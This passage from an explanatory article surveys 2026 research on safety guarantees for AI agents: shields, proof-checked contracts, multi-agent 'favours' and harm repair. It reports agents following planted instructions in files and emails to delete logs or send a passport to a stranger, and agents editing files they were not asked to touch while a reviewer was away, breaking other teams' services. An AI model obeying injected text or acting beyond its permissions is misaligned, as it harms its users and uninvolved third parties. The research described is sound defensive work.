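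Baheri and Wei put the same shield around the scripted agent and small open language models, in seven configurations that each ran 150 tasks. In 39 of the 150 tasks, a file contained planted instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the share of tasks that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent across the configurations. With the shield, none of the 1,050 runs ended in harm. The largest model completed 55.3 per cent of its tasks with or without the shield. A smaller model's completion rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent, because the shield blocked premature commands and the model then went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

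### A fraudster who recognises the new model

The certificate depends on the list of possible results being complete and on the chosen facts capturing everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei estimate that if history missing from those facts can shift one percentage point of probability from one result to another, the limit for a ten-step task rises by up to ten points. A statistical test can reveal a missing fact, as it did when they removed "someone has confirmed the change", but passing the test does not prove that no facts are missing.

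The agent must also be able to stop safely at any moment. An agent that edits files usually can, but one that cancels a family's hotel booking and stops before making another leaves them without a room.

When an agent works among people, the assumption that matters most is that a tool call has the same possible results, with the same probabilities, whichever agent makes it. A file system responds to "delete" in the same way whoever sends the command, but people often respond differently depending on who is acting. Baheri and Wei exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity.

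Suppose the company in the invoice example replaces its model. Fraudsters recognise the new model's emails, find it easier to fool and send it many more forged invoices, and 10 per cent of its payments now go to them. The state is still "the invoice matches an order" and the action is still "pay", but the true risk is three times the certified 3.3 per cent. The logs and the calculation were correct, but the company relied on the certificate to change models without new tests, and that change altered the fraudsters' behaviour.

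New logs would help only until the fraudsters adapted again. It would be better to permit payment only after a member of staff has confirmed the bank details by telephone, if that rules out fraud. When no listed result of any permitted action can lead to harm, the certified risk is zero, however often anyone attempts fraud. But the agent then has to wait for a telephone call before each payment.

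### A proof before every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a scheme that uses mathematical proofs instead of probabilities. The people involved write a contract in a formal language, with clauses that must hold at every moment. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock and must attach a proof to each tool call. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is correct.

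The tool's model lists everything that could happen during the call, including changes made by others, such as a hotel cancelling or a price rising. The agent must prove that the clauses will hold throughout the call, whichever of these events occur. The proof must also cover every possibility the agent cannot rule out from what it is allowed to see.

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may spend at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels that an agreed assessor has rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission. Later, it follows instructions in an email and tries to send the passport to a stranger. The Airlock blocks both calls because no valid proof exists for either, so it does not need to detect the agency's motive or recognise the email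 as a trick.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, for any agent and any sequence of requests. They have checked their results in Lean, a system for machine-checked proofs. The theorem assumes, among other things, that:

- the proof checker and the Airlock work as designed
- the tools' models include everything that can really happen during a call
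- the Airlock's records describe the world correctly
- the clauses are enough to protect what the parties care about
- the agent can affect the protected system only through the Airlock

None of these concerns the agent's intentions. The Airlock has its own routine for waiting, correcting problems or ending the contract. Because stopping may not be safe, someone must prove beforehand that this routine satisfies the clauses. The routine serves much the same purpose as the stored emergency manoeuvre in the Munich method.

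Fraudsters who target a particular AI model would not invalidate this proof merely by trying more often, because it does not depend on how frequent attacks are. But if the model of the payment tool allows for the invoice being forged, and a clause forbids paying forged invoices, the agent cannot prove that the payment is safe and must find another way. Ciliberto and colleagues leave for later tests the question of whether agents can find such proofs quickly and cheaply enough for everyday work.

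### The other person with a bank card

Confining the agent to the Airlock stops it from going around the checks, but Ciliberto and colleagues state that removing an agent's direct access to a resource does not protect the resource from a service or another party that behaves unsafely.

Suppose the €2,000 limit covers everything spent from a shared account. The family has spent €1,200, and the agent proves that a €700 booking will bring the total to €1,900. While the booking is going through, a daughter buys a €300 ticket with her own card, and the total reaches €2,200. If the tool's model left out other people's spending, the Airlock accepted a valid proof, but the clause was still violated.

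The family could add the daughter's spending to the model. If her card has €300 left on its limit, the agent must keep that much in reserve and can spend only €500. If her card has no limit, the agent cannot prove that any booking is safe. Even waiting could violate the clause, because she might spend the money in the meantime.

The other solution, which Ciliberto and colleagues call custody, restricts who can use the resource instead of what the agent can use. Only the Airlock has the authority to pay, and the bank refuses instructions from anyone else. The Airlock records each instruction before sending it, because the bank may take the money before its reply arrives. Custody still relies on the bank to refuse unauthorised payments and to keep charges within the limits of each instruction. It suits a travel budget better than a shared calendar or a public road, which other people also need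 to use.

Even with full custody, the contract protects only what its parties chose to protect. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement may serve its parties while harming others. For example, a builder's AI could dump rubble on the neighbours' land. Their current theorem covers only one acting agent, and they leave the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper.

### Favours that harm an absent team

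Several agents can do harm together while each stays within its own permissions. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents, Alice and Bob, separate tasks in a shared collection of software. Alice needs a change to a settings file that Bob owns. She is supposed to ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that do not harm other teams, but the reviewer has become unavailable. Bob can still edit the file, and he often makes the change for her, though nobody has told him to help and he gains nothing from it. The change may break a service that belongs to an absent team.

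Across four models from different companies, agents did at least one such favour in 58.8 per cent of runs on a purpose-built test. The figure was 95 per cent in an adapted test with real software projects. Some tasks in the purpose-built test were traps, where the obvious change would break the absent team's service but a safe alternative existed. On these tasks, 43.7 per cent of favours did harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused almost no harm, while 25 to 75 per cent of the other three models' favours were harmful, depending on the model and its earlier tasks.

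Choudhury and colleagues' measurement is unusually clean because they could compare the same situation with and without the action, as aviation engineers do in simulation. They counted a favour as harmful only if the absent team's tests failed and then passed again once the researchers reversed the favour.

They then tried to reduce the harm with one model, GPT-6-Luna, on trap tasks only. A penalty for harmful favours, similar in purpose to the side-effect penalties for gridworld agents, cut the harmful share from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. Favours became less common too, falling from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent of tasks. Automatic reports about earlier damage worked about as well without making favours rarer. Converted into numbers of tasks out of 200, the results are:

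| | Harmful favour | Safe favour | No favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68 | 87 | 45 |
| Penalty for harm | 34 | 107 | 59 |
| Report listing recently edited files after a failure | 42 | 123 | 35 |
| Report identifying the change that caused the failure | 36 | 138 | 26 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, and safe ones became more common. This improved the average, but the absent team was still harmed in 34 tasks, so it is far from a guarantee in every case. All three methods also need tests that detect harm to the absent team, which means someone has to know that the team exists and what it relies on.

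Rules about who may do what had a larger effect. In a separate comparison, Choudhury and colleagues told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, and favours fell from 86 to 61 per cent of tasks. The agents stopped asking each other directly, but file owners saw the requests in the shared channel and volunteered. When the researchers instead told agents to edit only what their own task required, favours stopped. The agents that needed help then failed their tasks because the reviewer was still away.

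Choudhury and colleagues prove that a system enforcing this second rule prevents harm to absent teams if the reviewer approves only harmless changes and agents do no harm when they edit their own files for their own tasks. The assumption about agents' own edits is doubtful in ordinary software work, where a change made for a good reason often breaks something another team has built on it. They also describe a less restrictive rule that would allow a favour if a reliable check showed it was safe for everyone else, but they did not test this rule.

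### Repairing harm already done

An agent may be able to repair harm it has done. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people with programming skills to compare repair plans, and used the answers to draw up eight criteria for a good repair. These include speed, focus, respect for the user's choices and avoidance of "side harms" (new harm caused by the repair).

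In one example, an agent installs a software update that turns out to be malicious. The agent could then disconnect the computer from the network, restore the system from a backup or wipe the disk. Disconnecting is quick but might interrupt someone else's work. Restoring last night's backup might remove the malicious software along with everything a colleague saved today. If the malicious software would have left the colleague's files alone, restoring the backup would cause a new harm, even if it left the organisation as a whole better off.

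The repair therefore has a different baseline from the agent's work as a whole. A repair can improve on the damaged system and still leave people worse off than if the agent had never started. In that case, Baheri and Wei's certificate counts only the original damage, because their model does not allow a return from an unsafe state to a safe one.

Li and colleagues built 50 test scenarios and trained a small model on 1,130 human comparisons to choose among repair plans. People preferred its repairs to those of the unaided agent about 67 per cent of the time. That figure measures overall preference, not how often repairs cause new harm. People disagreed considerably about which plan was better, but they generally favoured quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones. The method assumes that something else has detected the harm, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some damage is irreversible.

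### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish rules for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that Claude facilitates through a third party's free action. It also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what an operator or user requests. By this standard, a file owner who makes a harmful edit unprompted is judged more harshly than one who makes it on a user's instructions. The first rule resembles the moral limit discussed earlier for harm through another person's choice, but it only gives such harm less weight, so it would not excuse an agent that knowingly helped the arms dealer.

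OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier version, introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had a section on balancing users' autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm. OpenAI meant that section to cover every reason for its models to refuse a request. In the same version, OpenAI explicitly endorsed intellectual freedom, the idea that people should be able to explore, debate and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions.

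Both documents guide a model's judgement in situations that nobody listed beforehand, which a shield or a formal contract cannot do. But neither sets an upper limit on how often a model will misjudge a situation or ignore the guidance. GPT-6-Luna did no favours in 20 runs when its instructions told it to edit only what its own task required, which is a good record, but for only one model. If the software platform blocked all other edits, the rule would hold for any model that could act only through the platform.
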